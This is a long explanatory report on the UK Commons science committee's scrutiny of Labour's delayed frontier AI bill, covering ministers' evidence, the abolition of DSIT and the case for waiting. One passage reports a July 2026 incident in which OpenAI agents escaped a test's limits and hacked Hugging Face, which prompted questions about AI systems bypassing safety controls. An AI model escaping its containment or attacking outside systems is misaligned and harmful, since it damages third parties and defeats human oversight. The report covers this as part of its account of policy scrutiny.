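# The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and the delayed UK frontier AI bill

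## The promised bill and the committee that scrutinised it

The AI bill is a proposed law that the Labour Party promised in 2024 but Labour ministers had still not introduced by December 2026. It was meant to put legal duties on the few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some people call it the AI safety bill or the frontier AI bill. Ministers never published a text, so the only guides to its contents are Labour's manifesto, one passage in a King's Speech and ministers' statements about it.

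The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee ("the committee") was responsible for questioning those ministers. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, has chaired this cross-party group of MPs since September 2024. The committee scrutinised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy until Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the department.

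### What Labour promised

Labour made its pledge on 13 June 2024, three weeks before the general election, as LBC reported in *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024). Its manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge did not cover the many firms that use AI or build smaller systems. The word "binding" mattered because the companies it did cover were already working under promises that nobody could enforce.

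After Labour won the election, the King opened the new Parliament on 17 July 2024 with the King's Speech, which sets out the laws the government plans for the coming session. He said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models (Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). The programme contained more than 35 new bills but did not propose a specific AI law, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). UKTN (2024), a technology news site, had expected an explicit commitment to an AI bill and noted that the speech did not make one.

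When a government names a bill in a King's Speech, MPs can expect to see it before the session ends, but an intention to seek appropriate legislation sets no such deadline for judging the delay. The manifesto's promise was firmer, but it had no date either.

At first, ministers behaved as though a bill was close. Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State at DSIT, promised to launch a consultation on the proposals "shortly". More than a year later, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney complained in *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (Politics Home, 2025) that DSIT had produced neither the consultation nor the bill.

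### The voluntary commitments, and what a law would add

The companies' existing promises were voluntary and dated from November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State at DSIT, described the results to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the following month (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). They included an agreement on pre-deployment testing, in which government experts examine a model before the public can use it. Donelan had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and they did. DSIT then published a document on emerging practice so that outsiders could compare the companies' policies.

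The AI Security Institute does the testing. It is a government body that grew out of a DSIT task force and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to Onwurah. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications: AI being used to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other DSIT programmes. He told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed, and set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute's findings give policymakers evidence about what the models can do, but they are not binding. Companies have promised to submit their models for testing, but the law does not require them to.

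Labour planned to change that by putting the existing arrangements on a statutory footing, which means writing them into an Act of Parliament. In *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, the law firm Osborne Clarke understood that the party wanted only to make sure companies followed the voluntary codes, without disrupting them. Developers of frontier AI would also have to release their safety data. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that Kyle wanted to put the institute on a statutory footing as well.

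A statutory footing would turn a company's promise into an enforceable duty. It would also give the institute a legal existence of its own, and perhaps legal powers. At present ministers can reshape the institute without an Act of Parliament. Kyle announced its new name at a conference in Munich, and Burnham has since moved it to a different department. A statutory basis would not necessarily make the institute a regulator. Olney wanted it to have regulatory powers, which is more than Kyle's published remarks clearly commit him to. Ministers also never settled in public what "safety data" covers, who would receive it, or what penalty a company would face for withholding it. Without a text, people who support an AI bill may well have different bills in mind.

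### What a select committee can and cannot do

The House of Commons set up its present system of select committees in 1979. Most of them shadow a single department. The House appoints each of these to examine its department's spending, administration and policy, and sets out their powers in its Standing Orders, principally No. 152, according to a note in the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). Onwurah's committee had this remit over DSIT and, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*, a wider remit to ensure that policy across all departments rests on sound scientific evidence.

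In practice a committee can do three things. It can call ministers, officials and outside experts to answer questions in public, and publish the transcript. It can write to ministers and publish the correspondence. It can also publish a report with recommendations, to which the government has to reply, usually within two months, the period given at the head of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). For a letter, the chair sets the deadline. When Onwurah wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September 2026, she asked for an answer by 18 September and said that she intended to publish it.

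None of these instruments can produce a law. Ministers decide what goes into the government's programme, and their reply to a committee can reject every recommendation. But a committee can put ministers' reasons on the record, so that others can hold them to what they said.

Onwurah took the chair on 11 September 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Chi Onwurah*. She had been a shadow science minister in opposition, and in her letter asking fellow MPs for their votes she promised to "focus relentlessly on accountability and delivery". Eleven MPs, including the chair, attended the session with Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, on 8 July 2026, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) shows. Most were Labour, and the rest were Liberal Democrats and Conservatives, including George Freeman, a former science minister.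 Most of the committee's members, like its chair, stood for election on the manifesto that contained the pledge, so pressure from the committee is not simply the opposition attacking the government.

The House of Lords has its own Science and Technology Committee, which is separate from Onwurah's, is made up of peers, and also questions ministers about AI. Kyle made his first select committee appearance as Secretary of State there on 5 November 2024, according to the committee's transcript, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

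### The previous committee's attempt

The committee had asked for AI legislation before Labour came to office. In August 2023, under its Conservative chair, Greg Clark, it published a report urging Sunak to put a bill in that November's King's Speech. According to a summary by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), the committee argued that if ministers missed that speech, a law could not take effect before 2025, and by then the European Union's AI Act might have become the standard everyone followed.

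Ministers put no AI bill in the speech. When Clark asked Donelan on 13 December 2023 whether to expect a bill that session, she said no, mostly because of timing. She told the committee that a law takes about a year to pass in Britain and the next set of models would arrive within six months, so voluntary testing would offer protection sooner. She also said that nobody yet fully understood the risks, and that a hasty law could stifle innovation, as some EU member states feared the EU's would.

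Clark pressed Donelan on a much smaller measure. The government had said in a March 2023 policy paper that it expected to give existing regulators a legal duty to have regard to its AI principles, such as safety, transparency and fairness. Clark asked how a one-clause bill creating that duty could stifle anything. Donelan answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that one aspect of AI alone, but she did not say what harm the clause would do. She did accept that every country would have to legislate eventually, so they disagreed only about when.

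Labour's AI bill differs from the 2023 proposal because it would place a duty on the companies that build the models, whereas the duty Clark had in mind would have fallen on regulators. The committee's situation has changed less, since under chairs from both main parties it has faced a government that accepted the case for some kind of AI law but did not introduce one.

### Turning points since 2024

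- 13 June 2024: Labour promises binding regulation in its manifesto.
- 5 July 2024: Peter Kyle becomes Secretary of State at DSIT.
- 17 July 2024: The King's Speech includes an intention to legislate on the most powerful models, but no named bill.
- 11 September 2024: Onwurah becomes chair of the committee.
- September 2025: Liz Kendall replaces Kyle.
- After 28 April 2026, when Westminster Brief listed motions for the coming session: A second King's Speech opens the 2026–27 session. No AI bill had followed by December.
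- July 2026: Andy Burnham becomes prime minister, Kendall leaves the government and Burnham abolishes DSIT.
- September 2026: The Commons rearranges its committees to match the new departments.

### What became of the committee

Kendall left the government on 20 July 2026 (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*), twelve days after she answered the committee's questions. Two days later, the government set out where DSIT's work would go in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Online safety and telecoms went to the culture department. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went, alongside a new AI Taskforce, to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

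Within a fortnight, Onwurah objected that the departments taking over DSIT's policy areas "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need", as Civil Service World reported in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026). On 4 September, she still signed the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

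By then Onwurah's committee had no department to scrutinise. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (13 September 2026) described the changes the Commons was due to agree the next day. The existing Business and Trade Committee would become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee and scrutinise the enlarged department. Onwurah's committee would become the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit would shrink to the Government Office for Science, a small office that gives ministers scientific advice. This had been the arrangement before DSIT was created in 2023.

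The committee devoted its 15 September hearing to the abolition. The notice for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists six outside witnesses, including the president of the Royal Society and the Tony Blair Institute's senior director of AI. It lists no ministers, though three had sent a joint letter the week before.

Onwurah kept her post. On 15 October, the Science and Technology Committee's *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026), on Parliament's website, described her as the committee's chair and included her remarks about its work continuing throughout this Parliament. The new name could cause confusion because the Lords committee has used it all along.

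Her committee can still ask about AI, which the public had listed among the subjects it wanted the committee to examine, but a Secretary of State no longer answers to it for AI policy. The BIST Committee, under the Labour MP Liam Byrne, quickly took up the subject. On 13 October it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The next day, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) announced a long-term inquiry. The BIST Committee's remit does not match AI policy perfectly either, because the institute and AI strategy now belong to the Cabinet Office, not to the department the committee shadows. Narayan, the AI minister, holds a post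 in both.

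## What ministers told the committee, and their case for waiting

Three ministers answered the committee's questions about the AI bill between December 2024 and December 2025, and the bill seemed further away with each minister's answers. Peter Kyle described what would be in it. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, said there was no bill yet, and Liz Kendall preferred a different approach.

### Kyle's two-part bill

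Kyle appeared before the committee on 3 December 2024, five months into the job. The bill came up at question 44 of 47 in the transcript, when the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked what its key components would be. Kyle said it would put the companies' voluntary code on a statutory footing and turn the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, into an arm's-length body, which is a public body that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

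He insisted that the first part would not change the substance of the rules. "I am not changing the voluntary code itself," he said, and he repeated the point for any companies listening. He wanted to legislate because he thought frontier AI had become too powerful to leave to the companies' own promises, and he did not think any politician could justify doing so on television. The second part would protect the institute from interference by ministers, "including me", by writing its long-term objectives into law.

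Kyle later clarified that by "the voluntary code" he had meant "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits", and the committee printed this as a footnote. An Act could have adopted a single code more or less as it stood, but the companies had made a collection of promises at more than one summit. Drafters would have had to decide which promises became duties, how precisely to word them and which companies they covered. This was probably a bigger job than Kyle suggested when he said he was "merely" changing their legal status.

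Gardner then asked what happens after a company releases a model. Kyle said that the institute would deal with safety before release and that each sector's regulator would take over afterwards. He said DSIT had "tasked every regulator" with assessing how AI would affect its sector. A second footnote makes a weaker claim, that DSIT was working with regulators so that they had the expertise they needed. Kyle promised a narrow AI law in this session, but he ruled out a comprehensive one from the start. He said that a law that tried to name every possible use of AI would end in over-regulation.

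### Vallance and the missing bill

Vallance appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 11 February 2025 (*Work of the Science Minister*, 2025). Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the government seemed to be regulating a technology when it should be regulating what people do with it: "You do not regulate a wheel; you regulate the car." Vallance replied that the government did regulate use. He said the planned law would be an exception to that approach, aimed at the most advanced frontier models, and would also put the institute on a statutory footing.

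Jon Pearce, a Labour MP, then asked about the bill's progress and whether it would make the institute better able to test models before release. Vallance said that the government was committed to bringing the bill forward and would consult "in due course", but he could not give a timeline. He said that the institute had a big role in testing and that the leading companies wanted to work with it, but he did not say whether they would have to. Pearce also asked whether Donald Trump's repeal of the previous US administration's executive order on AI had affected the drafting. Vallance replied, "There is no Bill at the moment," and said there were only discussions about what one might look like.

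This is hard to reconcile with Kyle's confident outline in December. He had also said in November 2024 that he would introduce the legislation within the next year, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Either ministers had reconsidered the bill's design over the winter or it had never been as settled as he suggested.

Over the following months, ministers described the bill in ways that do not fit together:

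- On 29 April, Vallance told lawmakers that the law would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks) and on superintelligence beyond that. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that ministers were holding the bill back for more advanced systems than people had expected.
- On 25 June, Chris Bryant, another DSIT minister, told the Commons that the government would introduce proposals as soon as it had some. The exchange is in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), part of the official record of Parliament.
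- On 2 July, Vallance wrote that the government was "looking at the case for legislation" that would deliver the manifesto commitment, in an answer republished as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- On 21 July, he told the House of Lords that ministers were now looking at "an AI Bill that would go across", in contrast to their usual approach of leaving AI to separate regulators (Hansard (2025)).

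Within eight months, ministers had described the bill as enforcing existing commitments, as covering systems that did not yet exist, and as cutting across sectors. They were still preparing the consultation that was meant to settle the matter. Vallance told the Lords that "it would be very wrong to try to rush this".

### Kendall's targeted measures

Kendall first appeared before the committee on 3 December 2025, three months after becoming Secretary of State. Asked how her vision differed from Kyle's, she said the two were "completely in alignment" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025)).

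Gardner asked about AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as their makers claim. DSIT wanted to support it with a new fund. Onwurah then asked, "Will we have an AI Bill before we have the assurance, yes or no?" Kendall said that the government would act where it needed to, on growth, regulatory problems and children's safety online. She was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah replied, "That sounds like a no," and called the next member.

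Kendall had turned down a broader bill than Kyle's, which was limited to frontier AI. The bill she described was closer to Vallance's cross-cutting bill of July, though no minister had ever set out what that would contain. Her answer therefore left open whether she had also dropped the narrow bill, and the committee did not ask her before she left. Onwurah said in closing that she would want something in writing about the future legislative programme.

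The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a clearer answer on half of Kyle's bill on 25 February 2026, when he appeared before a different committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. Onwurah, who attended as a guest, asked him whether there was a plan to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. Narayan said that no other body in the world had comparable access to models before release, and that he had "seen no reason to suggest" that the institute's design needed reform, according to the uncorrected transcript of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said he would keep the question under review. Kyle had wanted the change mainly to protect the institute from ministers, and Narayan's answer about access did not address that.

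### How often the committee asked

In the three sessions with Secretaries of State, only three of 235 questions concerned the bill or the testing regime it was meant to put into law: two of 47 in December 2024, one of 83 in December 2025 and none of 105 on 8 July 2026. The science minister faced closer questioning, since Pearce alone asked two questions about the bill by name.

The count is a crude measure, because the official numbering treats a one-line interruption as a question. These sessions also had to cover everything DSIT did, from physics funding to stolen mobile phones. But neither point easily excuses the July 2026 session, the committee's first with Kendall since the second King's Speech. The committee's transcript shows that members spent four numbered questions on whether the government should describe its research funding as "buckets". They also questioned her at length about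 online safety, on which the government did have legislation planned. Kendall left the government soon afterwards, so the committee never established in a public session with her what had happened to Kyle's proposal.

### The case for waiting

Ministers' main argument is that Britain already regulates AI. Narayan said this in a written answer on Parallel Parliament in December 2025, listing data protection, competition and equality law among the rules that apply. An employer who discriminates unlawfully is still liable if they use software to do it. Kyle argued in 2024 that existing regulators are best placed to judge how AI is used in their own sectors, as hospitals start using it to read scans and the National Grid to manage electricity. A general AI law would add to these rules, and companies could reasonably worry about which took precedence.

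This is a strong argument against one law for every use of AI. It is much weaker against the bill Labour promised, which concerned how a few companies build and test their models before anybody uses them. At the human rights committee, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system in advance if it looked too risky. He cited the conditions that data law sets for automated decisions, but said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release. Chakrabarti later reminded him that three regulators had told the committee that none of them could approve or reject a new AI product.

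Narayan responded that the AI Security Institute covers the period before release by working with the companies. A government minister told the Lords that it had tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). If companies already hand over their models willingly, compulsion might add little and could make them less forthcoming. But it is unclear what happens when a company breaks a voluntary commitment. In the July 2025 debate, Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, said that Google had agreed at Bletchley not to release frontier models without a safety card explaining how they had been tested, and had then released Gemini 2.5 without one. Vallance agreed that safety was very important and described the institute's work, but did not say what the government could do about the missing card.

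Ministers also worry that a law would be out of date before it took effect. Vallance told the committee that "if you over-regulate in fast-moving technologies, you kill them", although he added that missing a danger was a problem too. Kendall gave the best evidence for the worry in July 2026, when she said that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years from the first idea and was still not fully in force. AI chatbots had barely existed when the debate began. She called the process "unbelievably and probably unacceptably slow" and was willing to consider almost any way of speeding it up, pointing out that MPs vote on a Finance Bill every year. But if Parliament needs eight years to regulate a technology, a government that expects to need a law has good reason to start early and to write duties that it can update.

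The case for waiting also rests on investment. In the Lords in November 2025, one peer, citing only "recent analysis", said that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the formation of AI companies and could cost a business with a high-risk system up to €500,000 a year. The minister called this "an extremely good point". The peer also said that smaller firms were hit hardest. Even if the figures are right, they concern a much wider law than the one Labour promised, which would have left small firms out. Another peer in the same debate argued that investors want certainty, and cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 72% of people said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were specific regulation.

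Kendall's remaining argument to the committee was that the government can deal with gaps as it finds them. Chatbots are the best example. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites, so a chatbot that did none of these things could fall outside it. Kendall said in December 2025 that the government was looking into this. The Crime and Policing Bill was already before Parliament, so ministers could use it to act faster than any general AI bill would have allowed. By late February, they had asked Parliament for powers to close the gap. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they had also promised to ban nudification apps, which create fake nude images of real people.

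This approach only works if somebody is looking for gaps in regulation. Onwurah reminded Narayan that her committee's predecessor had asked in 2023 for an analysis of where regulation fell short on AI, and asked whether the government had finished it. He said he had not seen "a single look" across the whole field, and described DSIT's work on online safety. When she asked whether every regulator had carried out a review, he could not speak for those outside his department and offered to reply in writing. About fifteen months earlier, Kyle had told the committee that DSIT had given every regulator that task.

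It also gives more weight to harms that have already happened, which Narayan saw as a virtue. Just back from an AI summit in India, he told the human rights committee that international discussion had made a "very helpful shift" from "abstract, very long-term questions" towards the risks people face now.

### Burnham puts an international agreement first

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, on which the select committee chairs sit. Liam Byrne asked him about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI without human involvement. Burnham replied by reading from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the letter. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development,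 though how far it would go was "highly uncertain". It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham said self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

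Burnham responded by calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out, but he did not promise the bill. He intends to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In December, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that he had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

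Vallance had given the committee an early version of this argument in February 2025, when Onwurah asked whether British rules would diverge from the EU's. He thought it "pretty pointless" for one country to have entirely its own rules, and expected countries to differ at first and then converge. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British law would have limited influence over what they do elsewhere. If the main powers agreed on principles first, Parliament could write them into law and would be less likely to have to start again.

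Burnham's position is easier to defend than Kendall's in one respect, because it does not depend on existing law being good enough. But the G20 cannot impose duties on companies, so Britain would still need an Act to make its part of any agreement enforceable. The timing of that Act would now depend on negotiations with governments including those of the United States and China.

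## The committee's case against further delay

Most of the pressure for the AI bill came from Onwurah herself, in interviews, debates and letters that she signed as chair. A select committee takes a collective position mainly in its reports, which its members agree before publication. By late March 2026, Beyond the Vote listed 32 inquiries the committee had opened since the election, and none had frontier AI or the AI bill in its title. Two of them dealt closely with AI, one through copyright and the other through misinformation.

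### Onwurah's complaint in March 2025

On 22 March 2025, Onwurah publicly urged the government to bring the bill forward instead of delaying it to please Donald Trump, according to The Guardian's *Labour Head of Commons Tech Group Warns No. 10* (2025). TechRepublic reported two days later that she had understood the bill was "coming soon" when Kyle promised in November 2024 to legislate within a year, but now doubted it. She said the committee had raised the missing bill with Vallance and asked him whether the delay was a response to criticism of Europe's approach to AI by the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, and Elon Musk.

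Speaking for the committee, she said that members had asked about the bill, and the transcript of Vallance's February hearing confirms that they had. She raised the possibility of American influence as a question, but the newspaper summarised it as an accusation. A DSIT spokesperson replied that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate, was still refining its proposals and would consult in due course. The quoted reply did not address American influence.

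Onwurah had raised a related subject in the Commons on 12 February, after Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. She asked Kyle to elaborate on the concerns about global governance and national security that a government spokesperson had mentioned (Hansard (2025)). Kyle instead talked about what Britain had signed in Paris, including statements on sustainable AI and cyber-security, and said that the government would always put the national interest first.

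There was still no bill by June, but Onwurah (2025) did not mention it in *Defining our optimal role in the global AI ecosystem*. Writing as committee chair, she was "delighted" that the prime minister had backed the AI Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading the use of AI. She wanted Britain to "go hard and fast" to catch up with its competitors, and she praised open-source AI, which outsiders can inspect and reuse, as a way to build trust. So ministers could not easily dismiss her as hostile to AI. But she did not explain how a law on frontier AI should treat open models, which a company cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

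### The joint letter about "AI Bill"

That same month, Onwurah signed a letter about a working group on AI and copyright. It is easy to mistake for a demand for the frontier bill because the file is named "Joint letter to DSIT re AI Bill" in the official record, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Joint letter from the Chairs of the Liaison Committee* (2025).

Parliament was then in the last stages of considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had become part of a dispute over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. In *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Kyle (2025) announced on 6 June that a cross-party group of parliamentarians would contribute to the government's work on the problem. Ministers had also proposed amendments to the bill requiring the government to report on subjects such as the training of AI models overseas.

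In *Joint letter from the Chairs of the Liaison Committee*, Hillier, Dinenage and Onwurah (2025) objected to how the government had invited committees to join a group that helped ministers consult. Meg Hillier chaired the Liaison Committee and Caroline Dinenage the Culture, Media and Sport Committee. DSIT had sent the invitations to general committee inboxes on a Friday evening, and by Saturday morning the government was speaking in a broadcast as if the committees had accepted. The three chairs called this "haphazard at best". They also worried that people would confuse the group with the committees that hold ministers to account, especially as two of those committees were already examining "AI and copyright" under that title.

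Kyle replied on 19 June, apologising for not consulting the chairs first and making clear that DSIT would run the group. The chairs had quickly won a concession, but only on procedure. Their letter is good evidence that committees can make a minister respond when he treats them carelessly, but it does not indicate that the committee had collectively asked for the AI bill.

The committee's other published letters provide similar evidence. In its *Correspondence* list, which runs to 10 December 2025, Onwurah writes about TikTok's safety staff, phone theft, research funding and the government's AI growth zones, but no title refers to an AI bill. The titles don't show everything the letters cover, however. Onwurah sent Vallance follow-up questions on 20 February 2025, nine days after he said there was no bill, and he answered on 12 March, but the list describes both letters only as follow-ups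 to the hearing.

### The misinformation inquiry

The committee opened its inquiry into social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms in November 2024 and reported in July 2025. The minister for AI and online safety wrote about the government's response on 18 September, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Beyond the Vote lists a February 2026 letter to the committee from Ofcom, the communications regulator, about intimate deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. It also lists a follow-up inquiry that opened on 16 March.

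A law on misinformation would serve a different purpose from Labour's AI bill, because it would govern what a service shows its users. Under such a law, a company could label every AI-generated image and still refuse to let the AI Security Institute examine its next model.

### After Kendall declined to promise a bill

A week after Kendall's hearing on 3 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. He asked for an AI bill with cross-party support. Onwurah intervened to say that when she worked for Ofcom, Britain had refrained from regulating the internet in order to support innovation. Large companies had then taken over most of it, she said, and it lacked the variety and safety that people might want (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

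This is a good answer to ministers who fear that rules will drive innovation away, because it suggests that having no rules can also hurt small firms. It is a weaker argument for the bill Labour promised. Duties on a handful of frontier developers might make their models safer but would do little to stop those developers dominating the market, which competition law would address more directly.

Speaking as chair, Onwurah then said that Kendall had assured the committee she would legislate where there was a need, "although she did not commit to an AI Bill". Onwurah said the committee would hold Kendall to account "on that commitment", meaning the general assurance, which is much easier to satisfy than the manifesto pledge.

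Mohamed also suggested a dedicated select committee for AI. Onwurah replied that the existing committees were all already looking at AI. Within a year, her own committee no longer had a department to scrutinise.

At the end of the December hearing, Onwurah wanted something in writing about the government's legislative programme. Kendall sent a letter on 18 December, which appears in the Science and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), described generally as follow-up from the session. Next to it is a letter from Onwurah about a life sciences deal with the United States. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's publications for that session include no separate letter from her about the legislative programme.

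The letters sent before and after Kendall's final hearing, in July 2026, do not seem to have covered a frontier AI bill, as Beyond the Vote's summaries of them do not mention one. Kendall's letter of 29 June, *Correspondence from Secretary of State* (2026), included a social media ban for under-16s, the regulation of chatbots, stolen phones and planning rules for data centres. Onwurah followed up on 15 July, in *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026), with questions on research cuts, the cost of a pharmaceuticals deal and the safety of switching off 2G phone networks.

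One of Onwurah's July complaints would also have applied to frontier AI. Ministers had set up an Online Advertising Taskforce in 2023 to "drive ambitious non-legislative action", and she was disappointed that Kendall could not point to anything it had done about harmful but legal content. She asked for replies by 21 August, but Kendall had left by then.

### The questions to Narayan

On 4 September 2026, Onwurah finally put the choice between voluntary commitments and law to a minister in writing. The occasion was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In her letter to Narayan, which the House of Commons published, she asked:

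- what the government thought the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework;
- what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether Narayan thought them adequate;
- what ministers had discussed with frontier developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing safety controls, and how confident they were in the companies' pre-deployment evaluations;
- whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident", or whether the government was considering additional statutory requirements.

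These questions are better than a general complaint about delay. The voluntary system was designed mainly for testing models before public release, but these agents did their damage during a test. A duty to submit finished models to the institute might not have prevented that. Onwurah also asked about reporting, which Kyle had not covered when he described the bill to her committee.

She did not, however, mention the manifesto, the King's Speech or the AI bill, so a minister could simply reply that the government was keeping statutory requirements under review, without explaining what had happened to its earlier promise. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he put an international agreement first.

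The second half of the letter was about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing to the company. She also asked when a conflict would become too serious for Clifford to manage by recusing himself from individual decisions. A frontier AI law would bind Anthropic, so the appointment gave her a reason to ask how independent the government's advice on AI is.

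### Trust, accountability and certainty

Onwurah has long linked regulation to trust. In her June 2025 article she wanted Britain to become a "trusted, innovative and ethical leader" in developing and governing AI. Another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took the argument further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report says Britain will benefit fully only if AI spreads through the economy, and that this "will not happen if AI is not trusted".

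People evidently use AI without waiting for a law to make it trustworthy, so the prediction that they won't adopt it until then is too strong. Danny Chambers, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the December 2025 debate that one in three British adults had relied on chatbots for mental health advice, partly because of long waiting lists. Trust probably matters more to a hospital or a bank, which has to answer for the systems it buys. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* (2026), Chris Holmes, a peer campaigning for a law, cites 89% public support for an independent AI regulator, a figure he took from elsewhere. It suggests that people want protection, but not that they will refuse to use AI until they get it.

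The argument about accountability is stronger. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less money and are less able to spot a fault in the model. It makes sense to put duties on the company that can prevent the harm. But Kyle described his bill as a way to enforce safety commitments, and he did not tell the committee that it would change who pays when something goes wrong. *Guardrails for growth* treats statutory access to models and liability as separate gaps. A short frontier bill could deal with access without dealing with liability.

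Supporters of legislation also say that business needs certainty. Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call* reported on the launch of Holmes's paper in February 2026, where speakers said that the lack of a cross-industry law left company boards exposed to legal, financial and reputational risk. The event was held to call for such a law, so the speakers may not be typical of business. They also wanted a much broader law than Labour had promised. An Act that applied only to OpenAI, Google and a few others would do almost nothing to clarify the obligations of a retailer that uses a chatbot.

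Frontier developers have a reason to want certainty, because ministers have been telling them since July 2024 that a law is coming but have not settled what it will require. A draft bill would let developers prepare. If ministers no longer intend to introduce one, saying so would at least let developers, and the MPs who have been asking, stop waiting.

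## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

### Why the bill slipped

In 2025 ministers said they were still refining their proposals. That does not explain why a bill Kyle had expected within a year had not appeared after two. Ministers may have wanted to avoid friction with the Trump administration, or a dispute over copyright may have enlarged the bill and slowed it down. Ministers may also have changed their minds about legislating, or the political upheaval of 2026 may have delayed the bill.

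The American explanation rests largely on timing and rumour. Onwurah asked about it in March 2025, and DSIT's reply did not address it. In February 2026, Lord Rook, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, told Narayan that some members were "hearing rumours" about a technology deal with the United States. He asked whether Britain was now backing America to the detriment of its work with other countries. Narayan called the United States a key ally and listed the other governments he had met, but neither of them mentioned the bill.

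There is better evidence that ministers were worried about upsetting the companies. Narayan told MPs on 8 July 2026 that none of the leading developers was homegrown and that this "does limit the policy space". He described Britain's access to their models as "very tenuous" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chaired the session, said the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks. That dependence gives ministers a reason to be cautious about new legal duties, whatever the president thinks of them.

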